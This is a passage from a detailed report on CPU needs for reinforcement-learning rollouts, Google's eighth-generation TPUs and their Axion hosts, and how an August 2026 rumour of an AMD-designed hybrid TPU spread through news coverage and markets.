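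The starting figure of 256 rollouts is high for one accelerator, because a large model has to be spread over several chips. If eight chips share the rollouts, each chip needs only about 6 cores. Amazon's runs had 3.3 to 3.75 sandboxes per GPU on average, usually with two virtual CPUs (vCPUs) each. A vCPU here is one of the two threads that a physical core can run. Even if the sandboxes were busy 26 per cent of the time, the highest share consistent with the measurements, they would have used at most about two vCPUs, or one physical core, per GPU. DeepSeek ran up to 380,000 sandboxes on about 30,000 cores, and at that density 256 rollouts would need about 20 cores.

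At the list prices that Yan and colleagues used, a GPU cost about $20 an hour and a vCPU about 5 cents. The 51 cores in the example, or 102 vCPUs, would add about $5 an hour, a quarter of the price of the GPU. Amazon's own sandboxes cost only 1.7 to 4.0 per cent as much as its GPUs. A GPU that is idle a tenth of the time wastes $2 an hour, enough to rent 40 vCPUs. A laboratory therefore has good reason to buy more CPUs than it needs on average, and these can be in ordinary servers.

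### Keeping accelerators busy with software

A new chip is only one way to reduce waiting, and GPUs can waste a lot of time when software handles rollouts badly. *JigsawRL* (2026) reports that GPUs can be idle for more than half of the total time when rollouts use slow tools such as document retrieval. In tests with maths and database-query tasks, *TIDE* (2026) found that idle and inefficient GPU time made up 17 to 40 per cent of the GPU-hours in each step. Much of the idle time came from waiting for a few very long rollouts, which faster tool calls would do little to shorten.

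The simplest remedy is to work on other rollouts during a tool call, as Sebulba did. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes a system that does this by running many rollouts at once and preparing new environments in parallel. Software that instead reserves a place on the GPU for each paused rollout leaves many places empty. In *VenusRL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an average of 76.5 per cent of places were in use for a coding workload.

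Overlapping rollouts takes up accelerator memory. The accelerator stores intermediate results for each rollout, known as the KV cache, so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. The caches of hundreds of paused rollouts can fill the HBM. The software then deletes some of these results, and the accelerator has to recalculate them when the tool call ends. Zhang and colleagues gave priority to the rollouts that would complete the next training batch soonest, and their system trained up to 4.24 times as fast as an existing one.

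Asynchronous training removes a different wait by letting one group of accelerators keep generating while another calculates the update from rollouts that have already finished. In Gao and colleagues' tests, this overlap made training 1.52 times as fast as a synchronous system that already had several other improvements. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) reports average GPU utilisation of 93.2 per cent with an asynchronous system and 45.2 per cent with veRL, a widely used alternative, although the asynchronous system's developers made the comparison.

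The drawback is that the model learns partly from rollouts produced with old weights, which can make training unstable if the weights are too old. Gao and colleagues therefore discarded rollouts that had started more than one version earlier. Allowing two versions helped at first but slightly delayed reaching the target score. Short rollouts also finish first, so early batches can contain too many of them, and the model may learn a false link between length and reward. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the language model's developers had to choose rollouts for each batch by length and age to prevent this.

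Asynchronous training does not remove all the waiting either. In a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, Gao and colleagues found that the training GPUs were idle for up to 62 per cent of an iteration because they lacked finished rollouts. At Amazon, waiting for data took 65 to 78 per cent of the training GPUs' step time. On the path that Yan and colleagues traced, starting sandboxes took at most 0.9 per cent of the step, and running a single suite of final tests took 8 to 11 per cent. The sandboxes were idle most of the time, waiting for the model, so generation was probably the main cause of the delay. Extra CPU cores, in the package or elsewhere, would have removed only a small part of it.

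Many laboratories put the sandboxes on a separate pool of CPU servers, an arrangement called disaggregation. Amazon's cluster had 378 such servers with 96 vCPUs each in October 2026. A pool can grow without new accelerators, and several training jobs can share it. Xiao and colleagues saved up to 71.2 per cent of the outside resources by assigning CPUs to individual tool calls instead of whole rollouts. The network between the pool and the accelerators adds little delay. Gao and colleagues measured an average of 0.02 seconds per exchange.

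A shared pool is harder to run reliably. In one of Amazon's four sets of training runs, only 69.5 per cent of attempts to get a sandbox succeeded. Most failures occurred because other services on the cluster were unreachable, and the software had to retry. Memory is also a constraint, because a sandbox must keep its state while it waits. Zhang and colleagues found that operators reserve memory for the worst case, although use on one server averaged about 8 per cent.

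Some laboratories avoid a separate CPU pool by using cores they already have. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes training a small model with its sandboxes on the spare CPU capacity of the rented GPU servers, at almost no extra cost. It estimates that a separate pool for a larger reference run would cost about $1,700 on Amazon's cloud, or $3,500 to $8,100 from companies that rent out ready-made sandboxes. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes running up to 32,000 environments for another language model, LongCat, on about 400 machines, using whichever CPUs were idle. Where spare host cores are available, they are the cheapest alternative to a hybrid TPU.

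### Demand for CPUs in 2026

Whether hosts have spare cores depends on how many accelerators share a CPU. Wong and Patel gave the usual ratio as one CPU for every two or four accelerators. With four accelerators per CPU, the example of 51 cores per accelerator would take 205 cores on a single host, in addition to those the host needs for its own work.

They reported in February 2026 that AI laboratories were running out of CPUs for RL and were competing with cloud providers for ordinary servers. To show the scale, they cited a Microsoft data centre for OpenAI, where a 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage supports 295 megawatts of GPUs, a ratio of about one to six. Because the 48 megawatts include storage and CPUs that also manage data unrelated to tool calls, the ratio is an upper limit on what RL needs at that site.

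The chipmakers' behaviour supports the claim that demand rose. Intel's orders for data-centre CPUs rose unexpectedly in late 2025. According to Wong and Patel, it then moved production from PC chips to server chips, raised its planned spending on factory equipment and prepared to increase prices. AMD expected the server CPU market to grow by "strong double digits" in 2026 and was expanding its supply.

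It is less clear how much of this growth came from RL. Agents already in use also need CPUs to search the web and query databases, and cloud companies were replacing millions of old servers. SemiAnalysis also wrote the August client note, so its February report helps explain why the firm would find a hybrid TPU plausible but does not independently support the note.

Wong and Patel expected the need for CPUs to keep growing, because accelerators were gaining performance per watt much faster than CPUs were. The calculation above shows the same effect, since doubling the generation speed raises the number of cores needed from 51 to 85. DeepSeek's figures suggest that better sharing could offset much of this growth. The remedy Wong and Patel described in February was to put large CPU clusters close to the GPU clusters, and a laboratory can build those CPU clusters from standard servers.

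## Google's eighth-generation TPUs and their CPUs, April to August 2026

On 22 April 2026, at its Cloud Next conference in Las Vegas, Google announced TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference and reinforcement learning. Each chip can do the other's work, but less efficiently. Both use Google's own Axion CPU as the host. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, wrote in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the company had foreseen the rise in demand for inference several years earlier.

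The figures below come from Gupta and Mugazambi, but most of those for Ironwood come from Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. SRAM is the small, very fast memory on the compute dies.

| | Ironwood (2025) | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7,380 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
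| On-chip SRAM | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak speed | 4.6 petaflops (8-bit) | 12.6 petaflops (4-bit) | 10.1 petaflops (4-bit) |
| Chips per pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 |
| Network layout | 3D torus | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Host CPU | Intel x86 | Axion | Axion |

### TPU 8t

Pre-training sends huge batches of text through the model, so the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens. Speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chips do arithmetic and how well thousands of them work together. So TPU 8t has the higher peak speed of the two new chips, but less memory bandwidth than Ironwood. It reaches that peak using four-bit numbers, which double the output of its matrix units. Some steps of training need more precise numbers and run more slowly.

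A full pod has 9,600 chips and 2 petabytes of HBM. The chips form a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip connects to its nearest neighbours and the ends of each row connect to form a ring. This layout works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, as they do in much of training. A second network, Virgo, can join 134,000 chips in one data centre. A single failed chip can stop the whole calculation, so optical switches route around faults. Google aims for more than 97 per cent productive time.

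For a hybrid TPU, the most important change is how data reaches the chip. On earlier TPUs, data from storage went into the host's memory first and then on to the TPU. With TPUDirect, the storage system and network cards write straight into the TPU's HBM, which Google gives as one reason storage access is ten times faster than on Ironwood. The host still supervises the job and prepares any data that isn't ready to use. But most data no longer has to pass through it, so CPU cores in a hybrid TPU's package would have little to do during pre-training.

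### TPU 8i

A model that is generating text produces one token at a time for each user or rollout, and for every new token the chip has to read the weights again. It can spread the cost of that reading by working on several rollouts at once. With four-bit weights, each byte from memory holds two weights, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per rollout. If $B$ rollouts run together, the chip does $4B$ operations per byte. Its matrix units are fully busy only when this matches the ratio of peak speed $P$ to memory bandwidth $M$:

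$$B = \frac{P}{4M}$$

The result is about 480 rollouts for TPU 8t and about 290 for TPU 8i. With fewer than 290 rollouts, memory limits both chips, and TPU 8i is about 1.3 times as fast despite its lower peak. The estimate leaves out the KV cache, which adds memory traffic.

At Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, Google showed a TPU 8t package with six HBM stacks and a larger TPU 8i package with eight, ServeTheHome reported in August. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives TPU 8t only four stacks, but six fits the published capacity better because every stack on both chips would then hold 36 gigabytes. heise also lists Broadcom as the reported design partner for TPU 8t and MediaTek for TPU 8i.

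Vahdat wrote that the SRAM on TPU 8i keeps a model's "active working set entirely on-chip". That can be true only if the text is fairly short or the cache is spread over many chips. If a model stores a quarter of a megabyte per token, one chip's SRAM holds about 1,500 tokens. A coding rollout of 50,000 tokens needs 12.5 gigabytes, the SRAM of 33 chips. The larger HBM probably helps RL more. Before counting the weights, each chip's HBM can hold the caches of 23 such rollouts, up from 15 on Ironwood, so more rollouts can wait for tools without losing their caches.

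The network changed as well. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks. Those subnetworks may be on chips far apart, and a torus makes the trip long. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the longest route goes halfway round each ring:

$$\frac{8}{2} + \frac{8}{2} + \frac{16}{2} = 16 \text{ hops}$$

In the new layout, Boardfly, four chips share a tray, eight trays form a group, and optical switches connect up to 36 groups. With 1,024 active chips, any two are at most seven hops apart. Google says the layout improves latency by up to 50 per cent for workloads with heavy communication.

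TPU 8i also has a new unit, the Collectives Acceleration Engine, that combines results from different cores. Google put it on the input/output die, next to the network circuits, so that data doesn't have to travel to a compute die and back. The unit is far simpler than a CPU, but Google used it to move a job from the compute dies to another chiplet in the package, and a hybrid TPU would need the same kind of division.

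*What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) described TPU 8i as a system for inference and reinforcement learning. The pairing makes sense because reinforcement learning uses inference to generate rollouts, which took more than half of the average training step that Gao and colleagues timed at Alibaba.

### From x86 to Axion

Earlier TPU hosts used x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. Google Cloud's documentation lists AMD's EPYC Genoa as the host processor for Trillium, and Intel processors for v5p and Ironwood. With the eighth generation, Google replaced both companies' processors with Axion.

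Axion uses the Arm instruction set, so programs compiled for x86 generally must be recompiled to run on it. *Arm Axion Heads Google’s 8th-Gen TPUs as Cloud Pivots to Agentic AI* (James, 2026) reports that Google designed the processor around Neoverse V2, a core from the British firm Arm. The core is the kind of IP block AMD might supply for TPU v10. Google advertises up to 50 per cent more performance and 60 per cent better energy efficiency than comparable x86 processors, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google had not published the full specifications.

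### How many CPUs per TPU

TPU 8i has one Axion for every two TPUs, according to ServeTheHome's Hot Chips report and its earlier article, *Google TPU 8i for Inference and TPU 8t for Training Announced*. Gupta and Mugazambi's technical description gives no ratio. Vahdat wrote only that Google had "doubled the physical CPU hosts per server". Ironwood has one host for every four TPUs, so Vahdat's statement agrees with ServeTheHome's ratio if each new host has a single Axion. Neither ServeTheHome's ratio nor Vahdat's statement covers TPU 8t.

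The number of CPUs per TPU probably rose less than the usual ratios suggest, which are one to four for Ironwood and one to two for TPU 8i. An Ironwood host offers 224 vCPUs, or threads. Intel's largest processor of that generation, Emerald Rapids, runs 128 threads, so the host must contain two. Ironwood therefore already had one processor for every two TPUs.

| TPU | Host processor | TPUs per host | vCPUs per TPU | Host memory per TPU |
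|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5p | Intel Sapphire Rapids | 4 | 52 | 112 GB |
| Trillium | AMD EPYC Genoa | 8 | 45 | 180 GB |
| Ironwood | Intel Emerald Rapids | 4 | 56 | 240 GB |
| TPU 8i | Google Axion | 2 | not published | not published |

Google has not said how many CPU cores the TPU 8i host has. Google's largest Axion cloud machine has 96 vCPUs and 768 gigabytes of memory. If the TPU 8i host is the same size, each TPU would have 48 vCPUs, fewer than on Ironwood. But a Neoverse V2 core runs only one thread, so these would be 48 whole cores, compared with 28 on Ironwood. Each TPU would therefore have about 70 per cent more cores and 60 per cent more host memory. Arm and Intel cores differ in speed, so the core count is only a rough guide to the extra capacity.

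On this estimate, the host has nearly as many cores as the 51 per accelerator in the earlier example, which assumed a generous 256 rollouts. Amazon's sandboxes used at most about one core per GPU. So the cores in a TPU 8i host might be enough for many RL jobs, if the host's own work leaves them free and the sandboxes fit into its memory.

### Google's reasons

Vahdat's reasons for the extra hosts included delays in data preparation, which could leave TPUs idle, and power, which he said now limits data centres as much as the supply of chips does. He argued that by designing both the host and the accelerator, Google could save energy in ways that aren't possible when the two are designed independently. Google did not present the extra hosts as a measure for RL.

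The other reason was isolation. An Ironwood host divides its processors, memory and network cards into two halves, known as NUMA nodes. A program running in one half can use memory in the other, but more slowly, so Google Cloud advises customers to keep each part of a job within one half. With twice as many hosts, each serving half as many TPUs, programs would need memory from the other half less often. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) describes the hosts as handling tasks such as data input and output. These are reasons to put a fast CPU close to the TPU, though not necessarily in the same package.

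For RL itself, Google offered separate CPU servers. Vahdat and Lohmeyer recommended cloud machines with Axion processors for running agents' tools, and machines with Intel and AMD processors for calculating rewards and coordinating agents. Many laboratories already use this disaggregated arrangement. Google also expects some environments to need much less CPU work. Gupta and Mugazambi wrote that the new TPUs could run world models such as Genie 3, a Google DeepMind neural network that simulates an environment for agents to practise in. Such an environment runs mostly on accelerators, as the simple games in DeepMind's Anakin system did in 2021.

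Vahdat nevertheless expected demand for CPUs to grow. He told reporters at the conference that general-purpose computing was "going to make a comeback" because agents create sandboxes, build code and run it (TechTarget, *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*). If a TPU takes two to three years from design to deployment, Google probably settled most of the eighth generation's design in 2023 or 2024, before the shortage of CPUs for RL that SemiAnalysis described in February 2026. TPU v10 is late enough for Google to have planned it with that shortage in mind.

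By the summer of 2026 Google was probably already adding CPU capacity per TPU, which makes the reported hybrid chip more plausible. But Google also had its own server CPU, Axion, which ran beside its newest TPUs and used a core supplied by Arm. The SemiAnalysis note, as quoted by tbreak, suggested that AMD's CPU designs "could also be a draw", but it is unclear why Google would need AMD's cores when it could put Axion's in the package. Google had not switched entirely to Axion, though. In November it added TPU 8i Max and TPU 8tx, and TPU 8tx uses AMD EPYC hosts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*.

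### Frozen v2

At the April conference Vahdat also said that "two chips might become more", because general-purpose CPUs were improving by only about 5 per cent a year and new workloads might need their own chips. On 20 July, The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* described a much narrower design, citing two people with direct knowledge of the project, which is informally called Frozen v2.

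A TPU can run any model, but that flexibility takes extra time and energy. Frozen v2 would have part of the architecture of Gemini, Google's main family of language models, built into its circuits. Google could still change the weights, so the chip could run new versions of Gemini as long as Google kept the same architecture. An earlier proposal, led by Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean, would have fixed the weights as well. Google dropped it because a chip tied to one version of a model would soon be obsolete.

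Engineers working on Frozen v2 projected that it would generate 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*, Google hoped to deploy the chip as early as 2028 but reportedly had not decided how much of the model to fix in hardware. The basic idea works at a small scale. In February, the Toronto start-up Taalas launched a chip with an 8-billion-parameter language model wired into it, and claimed 17,000 tokens a second for each user. Google did not confirm Frozen v2, and a spokesperson said that not every project goes into production.

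Frozen v2 would give up flexibility to save power, while a hybrid TPU would add a general-purpose processor, so one project is little evidence of the technical case for the other. But Google reportedly planned to make far fewer Frozen v2 chips than TPUs and saw them partly as a trial. If that is right, the company is willing to pay for a specialised design before it makes enough chips to bring down the cost of each one.

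## The August 2026 report and its source

The August articles about Google and AMD are all based on one short passage in a SemiAnalysis note for paying clients. Tom's Hardware printed the passage on 16 August. "Market chatter suggests [Google] is working with AMD on a TPU project," SemiAnalysis wrote, placing the project in the v10 generation. It named AMD's advanced packaging, especially SoIC, as a strength, and said AMD's CPU IP might also appeal because "Google and its customers are pushing for TPUs with on-package CPU cores" for reinforcement learning.

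SemiAnalysis was more sure of some of these claims than others. It described the AMD project as industry chatter. It stated as fact, without giving evidence, that Google was interested in on-package CPU cores. It only suggested that the two were connected, writing that AMD's CPU IP "could also be a draw".

The chatter could be right even if nobody is building a hybrid TPU, because AMD might be helping to package an ordinary one. Google could also build a hybrid TPU without AMD, using the Arm cores from Axion. The passage doesn't give a date or volume for the chip, or mention a contract.

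### From a client note to the news

Nobody who quoted the note gave its date, but investors were passing around an excerpt during trading on Friday 14 August, according to Daily H.E.A.T., an investment newsletter from the fund manager Tuttle Capital Management. The AMD passage was one of three items in the excerpt. In another, SemiAnalysis cut its 2026 estimate for Broadcom's TPU work because production with one version of CoWoS packaging was proving hard to increase. It also lowered its TPU estimate for 2027, when it expected Meta and OpenAI to take more of Broadcom's packaging capacity. The excerpt did not connect AMD with either cut.

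The newsletter's author had read the excerpt and described the AMD item much as Tom's Hardware quoted it. This makes the quotation more likely to be accurate, but it is not evidence that the chatter is true.

An X account called Sean posted the AMD passage at 1.06 p.m. New York time that same Friday, based on the timestamp encoded in the post's ID. Two days later Anton Shilov covered the story for Tom's Hardware and credited SemiAnalysis "via Sean", so he apparently worked from the post rather than the full note.

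Network World followed on 18 August. Patrizio (2026), in *Reports*, attributed the plan to a "number of industry reports" and linked those words to Shilov's article and Sean's post. Shilov had quoted Sean, so both links lead to the same few sentences. Patrizio also linked the word "reportedly" to a Seeking Alpha article about a comment from the brokerage Wedbush Securities. Wedbush was reacting to the rumour and had no separate information about the project, so all three links trace back to one source.

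By then the story had spread to other languages. Multiplayer.it's Italian headline, *Google potrebbe collaborare con AMD per la TPU di decima generazione*, says only that Google might work with AMD. In Turkish, DonanımHaber's *Google ve AMD'nin yeni nesil TPU iş birliği gündemde* presents the project as an allegation. Around 20 August the market research firm TrendForce, citing Tom's Hardware, repeated the story with the qualifier "if confirmed".

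### What each writer added

Reports use the names v10t and v10i for the expected training and inference chips of the tenth generation. SemiAnalysis mentioned neither in the quoted passage. Several of the claims that readers met in August came from the journalists who wrote about it:

| Claim | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google is working with AMD on a v10 project | SemiAnalysis | "Market chatter" |
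| Google and its customers want CPU cores in the TPU package | SemiAnalysis | Stated without evidence |
| AMD's packaging and CPU IP could attract Google | SemiAnalysis | Its own judgement |
| AMD is unlikely to build v10t or v10i | Shilov, Tom's Hardware | Inference from Google's experience |
| One CPU per accelerator is sometimes best | SemiAnalysis, according to tbreak | Not in the quoted passage |
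| Sharing a package would reduce delays | Patrizio | The shorter distance between the chips |

Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that Google "reportedly taps AMD to design next-generation TPU", whereas SemiAnalysis had written only "working with", which is much vaguer. The headline's "next-generation" also doesn't fit the tenth generation, because the one after TPU 8t and 8i is the ninth. Shilov's opening sentence, that Google "has teamed up with AMD", is firmer than chatter, although he attributed the claim to the note and soon added "if accurate".

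Later in the article, Shilov argued that Google hardly needed AMD for a conventional TPU, although that is the most obvious reading of his headline. Google has long experience with accelerators and has Broadcom as a design partner. He concluded that AMD probably wouldn't implement v10t or v10i. He suggested that Google might instead want something a CPU maker could provide, such as CPU IP, programmable logic, interconnects or packaging knowledge.

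This argument is reasonable, and it fits Su's stated preference for projects that combine AMD's IP with the customer's. But Google could add a design partner for reasons other than missing skills, such as extra capacity or leverage in price negotiations. It brought in MediaTek while it already had Broadcom. AMD's weaker SerDes are probably a better reason for doubt.

tbreak then credited this argument to SemiAnalysis. Its article of 17 August has SemiAnalysis arguing that AMD is unlikely to implement v10i or v10t, when Shilov had drawn that conclusion himself. The mistake matters because SemiAnalysis tracks Google's suppliers and might know which firm is building which chip. Shilov was reasoning from public facts.

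Coverage also became more confident about the idea of a separate v10 chip for RL and agents. Tom's Hardware raised it as a question in a subheading. A day later, tbreak wrote that if the report was accurate, the notable development was that Google was considering such a chip. That doesn't follow, because the quoted passage could be entirely accurate without Google planning a special version. The Chinese hardware site 超能网 (Expreview) was more careful in *谷歌邀请AMD设计下一代TPU* (2026), which called the idea outside speculation.

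超能网 also changed Shilov's reason that AMD was hardly needed, citing Broadcom's expertise in accelerators instead of Google's. Another Chinese article, IT之家's *传闻谷歌找上 AMD，扩展 TPU v10 合作对象* (2026), kept the words "market rumour" and described the note as leaked, but it changed SoIC to SoC, short for "system on a chip". Many companies can design an SoC, but experience with SoIC stacking is much rarer, so the error removed the most specific reason SemiAnalysis had given for choosing AMD.

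The claim about CPU ratios is harder to trace. According to tbreak, SemiAnalysis "adds that a 1:1 CPU-to-accelerator ratio is optimal in some cases". The passage that Tom's Hardware quoted contains no ratio, and in their February report for SemiAnalysis, Wong and Patel described one CPU for every two or four accelerators as usual. SemiAnalysis may well have made the claim elsewhere, since the best ratio for particular jobs can differ from the usual one. But tbreak had already credited the firm with one of Shilov's conclusions, so its attribution isn't enough to establish the source. Either way, a 1:1 ratio wouldn't require a shared package, because Google could put more Axion processors on the server boards.

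Patrizio wrote that the companies "are exploring a hybrid AI accelerator", combining the AMD rumour with the remark about CPU cores as though SemiAnalysis had reported a single plan. He also added the expectation of lower latency, explaining that data now has to pass from one physical chip to another and that a shared package would shorten the distance, though he said it was unclear by how much. Whether this would speed up RL depends on how much of its running time is spent moving data between the chips, and SemiAnalysis made no claim about that in the quoted passage.

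Some of Patrizio's background was also out of date. He wrote that Google pairs TPUs with standard x86 processors, but cited Google's technical description of TPU 8t and 8i, which use the company's Axion processors. He then compared the hybrid to PC processors that contain a small GPU, and wondered whether a TPU inside an AMD package would match a separate TPU. SemiAnalysis had instead described a TPU with some CPU cores added, which could leave the accelerator almost full-sized, as in AMD's MI300A.

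Neither Google nor AMD had commented when tbreak published its article on 17 August. Companies often decline to discuss unannounced chips, so their silence is weak evidence for or against the plan.

### Wedbush and the share prices

Wedbush analyst Matt Bryson thought it would be notable if Google chose AMD over Broadcom, Marvell or Intel. Intel had recently been a popular guess for projects of this kind. He thought that, even as a rumour, the story showed how valuable ASIC design skills and IP blocks had become, and that one chip company's gain need not be another's loss while hardware was scarce. Zhitongcaijing's *Rumor has it that Google (GOOGL.US) will join hands with AMD (AMD.US)* (2026) reports his comments under a headline in which Wedbush predicts dramatic change in the industry, though his quoted remarks are much milder. According to the same article, which does not mention chatter,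 SemiAnalysis believes that Google "will use AMD to design" the tenth generation.

On Friday 14 August, when the excerpt was circulating, AMD rose 6.5 per cent to $514.13 and Broadcom fell 5.9 per cent. These moves are a poor guide to what investors made of the rumour, because both companies had other news that day. Daily H.E.A.T., a newsletter, gave the same warning and described the quick interpretation as AMD taking Google's business from Broadcom. Its author was considering buying Broadcom shares after the fall, so he had an interest in calling the drop an overreaction.

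StockStory's *AMD (AMD) Stock Trades Up, Here Is Why* (2026) attributes the rise to a $4.75 billion bond sale that AMD had just priced to pay for expansion in AI and data centres. It doesn't mention Google. Such explanations are often loose, and Garza (2026), in *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Shares Down 1.6%*, listed the same bond sale as both good and bad news for the shares. According to StockStory, AMD's shares had also moved by more than 5 per cent 50 times in the previous year, or about one trading day in five, so a rise of 6.5 per cent needs no special cause.

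Broadcom's fall was more unusual, since its shares had made only 19 moves of that size in a year. But Bank of America had published a note about financing risks at Broadcom, and SemiAnalysis's cuts to its TPU estimates were more direct bad news for the company than rumors about a chip several years away. Even if the excerpt moved the price, the AMD item may have had little to do with it.

On Monday 17 August, the first trading day after the Tom's Hardware article, AMD fell 1.6 per cent to $506.00 in light trading. Many interested investors could have read the excerpt on Friday, so Monday's trading doesn't show that they dismissed the story. Before the market opened on Tuesday, AMD was down more than 3 per cent and Alphabet, Google's parent company, nearly 1 per cent, according to Zhitongcaijing.

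On Wednesday Google and Marvell announced an agreement to develop custom AI chips. Broadcom fell about 4 per cent that day, which StockStory's *Why Broadcom (AVGO) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026) attributes to the Marvell deal. AMD fell 3.7 per cent, which StockStory's *AMD and Intel Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026) also attributes to the deal. Any later effect of the AMD rumour would be very hard to separate from the effect of the Marvell deal.

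### SemiAnalysis's record on TPUs

SemiAnalysis is the only source for the plan, so the report's credibility depends largely on how reliable SemiAnalysis is. Its best-known success concerns TPU sales. In November 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that it had told clients in early August about large upward revisions to Google's 2026 TPU orders from Broadcom. Anthropic's commitment to as many as a million TPUs, announced in October 2025, is consistent with such an increase.

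SemiAnalysis also reported in November 2025 that Google was selling TPUs to outside customers. A year later, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) said that events had proved the firm right "over and over again", naming Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as customers. Its link for OpenAI goes to a job advertisement for an engineer to work on TPU compilers. The advertisement suggests that OpenAI uses TPUs or plans to, but doesn't show how many it has bought. SemiAnalysis is judging its own work here, in articles that promote its paid data, so it has little reason to list its mistakes.

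The clearest correction is in the August excerpt, where SemiAnalysis lowered its TPU estimates for both 2026 and 2027, acknowledging that its earlier figures had been too high. This was a fairly ordinary forecasting error, since a packaging problem can appear after an analyst has made an estimate, and it is less serious than reporting a project that didn't exist.

These cases are only a partial guide to the AMD claim. An order for hundreds of thousands of TPUs involves TSMC, memory makers and server assemblers, so an analyst can compare reports from several suppliers. Far fewer people know about a chip in early design, and there are no shipments to count. The AMD claim was also worded more weakly. In 2025 SemiAnalysis described changes it "saw" in the supply chain, whereas in August 2026 it passed on chatter from others. Its good record with the first kind of claim doesn't show how often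 such chatter is true.

SemiAnalysis was at least well placed to hear about such a project. In a September 2026 article on Nvidia's Vera processor, it said that its paid model of the accelerator market included estimates for various v9 and v10 chips. It also said that it had sent clients several reports on how RL was raising demand for CPUs, and had covered large CPU deals between suppliers and AI laboratories. Its statement that Google's customers want CPU cores in the package may come from the same research, in which case that statement would be better founded than the AMD rumour.

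If no AMD-designed TPU appears, that alone won't show that the chatter was false. Google could have been talking to AMD in August and still never build the chip, as it dropped the fixed-weight proposal that came before Frozen v2.

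## How a TPU with CPU cores in its package would work

Neither Google nor AMD has published a design for a hybrid TPU, so estimates of its benefits have to rely on existing chips that place a CPU close to an accelerator, mainly Nvidia's Grace Hopper and AMD's MI300A. Their figures suggest that a shared package would have almost no benefit for RL on text and code. It would help more with very fast simulators, but a good link between the CPU and TPU on the circuit board would bring most of the same gain.

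### Three places for the CPU

The cores that run an environment can be in another server across the network, in a host on the accelerator's board, or in the accelerator's package. *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* (Vellaisamy, Turner and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes ordinary PCIe hosts from systems like Grace Hopper, where a Grace CPU and a Hopper GPU share a board and a much faster link, NVLink-C2C. Software normally copies data over PCIe in blocks. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) describes how each processor can instead read the other's memory directly over NVLink-C2C, in pieces of 64 or 128 bytes, while the hardware keeps their caches consistent.

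| Place of the CPU | Bandwidth in each direction | Delay | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another server | 25 GB/s | 20 milliseconds per exchange, mostly software | about 19 picojoules per optical module |
| Same board, PCIe 5 | 64 GB/s | 2.3 to 2.4 microseconds to start a GPU job | about 6.5 picojoules |
| Same board, NVLink-C2C | 450 GB/s | 2.8 microseconds to start a GPU job | 1.3 picojoules |
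| Same package | 200 GB/s (CPU cores), 3,000 GB/s (GPU) | 0.06 microseconds between CPU cores, without software | about 0.26 picojoules |

The delays come from different tests, so only the two middle rows are directly comparable.

**Bandwidth.** The network figure is for the Swiss supercomputer Alps, where each Grace Hopper has a 200-gigabit-a-second port, according to *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (Khalilov, Fusco and colleagues, 2024). Nvidia rates a full PCIe 5 link at 128 gigabytes a second in both directions combined. The package figures are memory speeds on the MI300A, whose peak is 5,300 gigabytes a second. In *Comparing CPU and GPU compute of PERMANOVA on MI300A* (2025), the GPU reached about 3,000 gigabytes a second and the CPU cores only about 200. Grace gets more than 400 from its own memory, according to *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading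 on Unified Memory Architecture* (2025), though it has three times as many cores as the MI300A. So putting CPU cores next to fast memory does not guarantee that they can use its full speed.

**Energy.** Nvidia says NVLink-C2C uses 1.3 picojoules per bit and is five times as efficient as PCIe 5, which implies about 6.5 picojoules per bit for PCIe 5. TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia expected up to 25 times the efficiency of PCIe 5 with advanced packaging, or about 0.26 picojoules per bit. These are a vendor's best cases. The network figure assumes a typical optical module that draws 15 watts to carry 800 gigabits a second. A connection needs a module at each end, and the switches also use power.

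The 20-millisecond delay is the average that Gao and colleagues measured at Alibaba. Data takes only microseconds to travel between two servers. To compare hosts, Vellaisamy and colleagues timed how long an empty job took to start on the GPU after the CPU called for it. It took 0.4 to 0.5 microseconds longer on Grace Hopper than on the two PCIe systems, even though Grace Hopper has a much faster link. They suggested that its CPU cores were slower or that its memory management took extra time.

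Distance adds little delay, because an electrical signal crosses ten centimetres of circuit board in about a nanosecond. Crossing between dies isn't slow either. Intel's Sapphire Rapids spreads its cores over four dies joined by EMIB, and a message between two cores takes 59 nanoseconds on average, according to Wong and Patel. On an earlier single-die Intel processor, it took 47 nanoseconds.

Citing Google, Patrizio reported a considerable lag between the CPU and the TPU, but the bottleneck Gupta and Mugazambi described was the time hosts needed to prepare data. More or faster CPU cores would fix that whether or not they were in the TPU's package.

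### A text rollout and a simulator

The time for one exchange between model and environment is roughly

$$t = s + L + \frac{D}{b}$$

where $s$ is the time the environment takes to do its work, $L$ the fixed delay of the exchange, $D$ the amount of data and $b$ the bandwidth.

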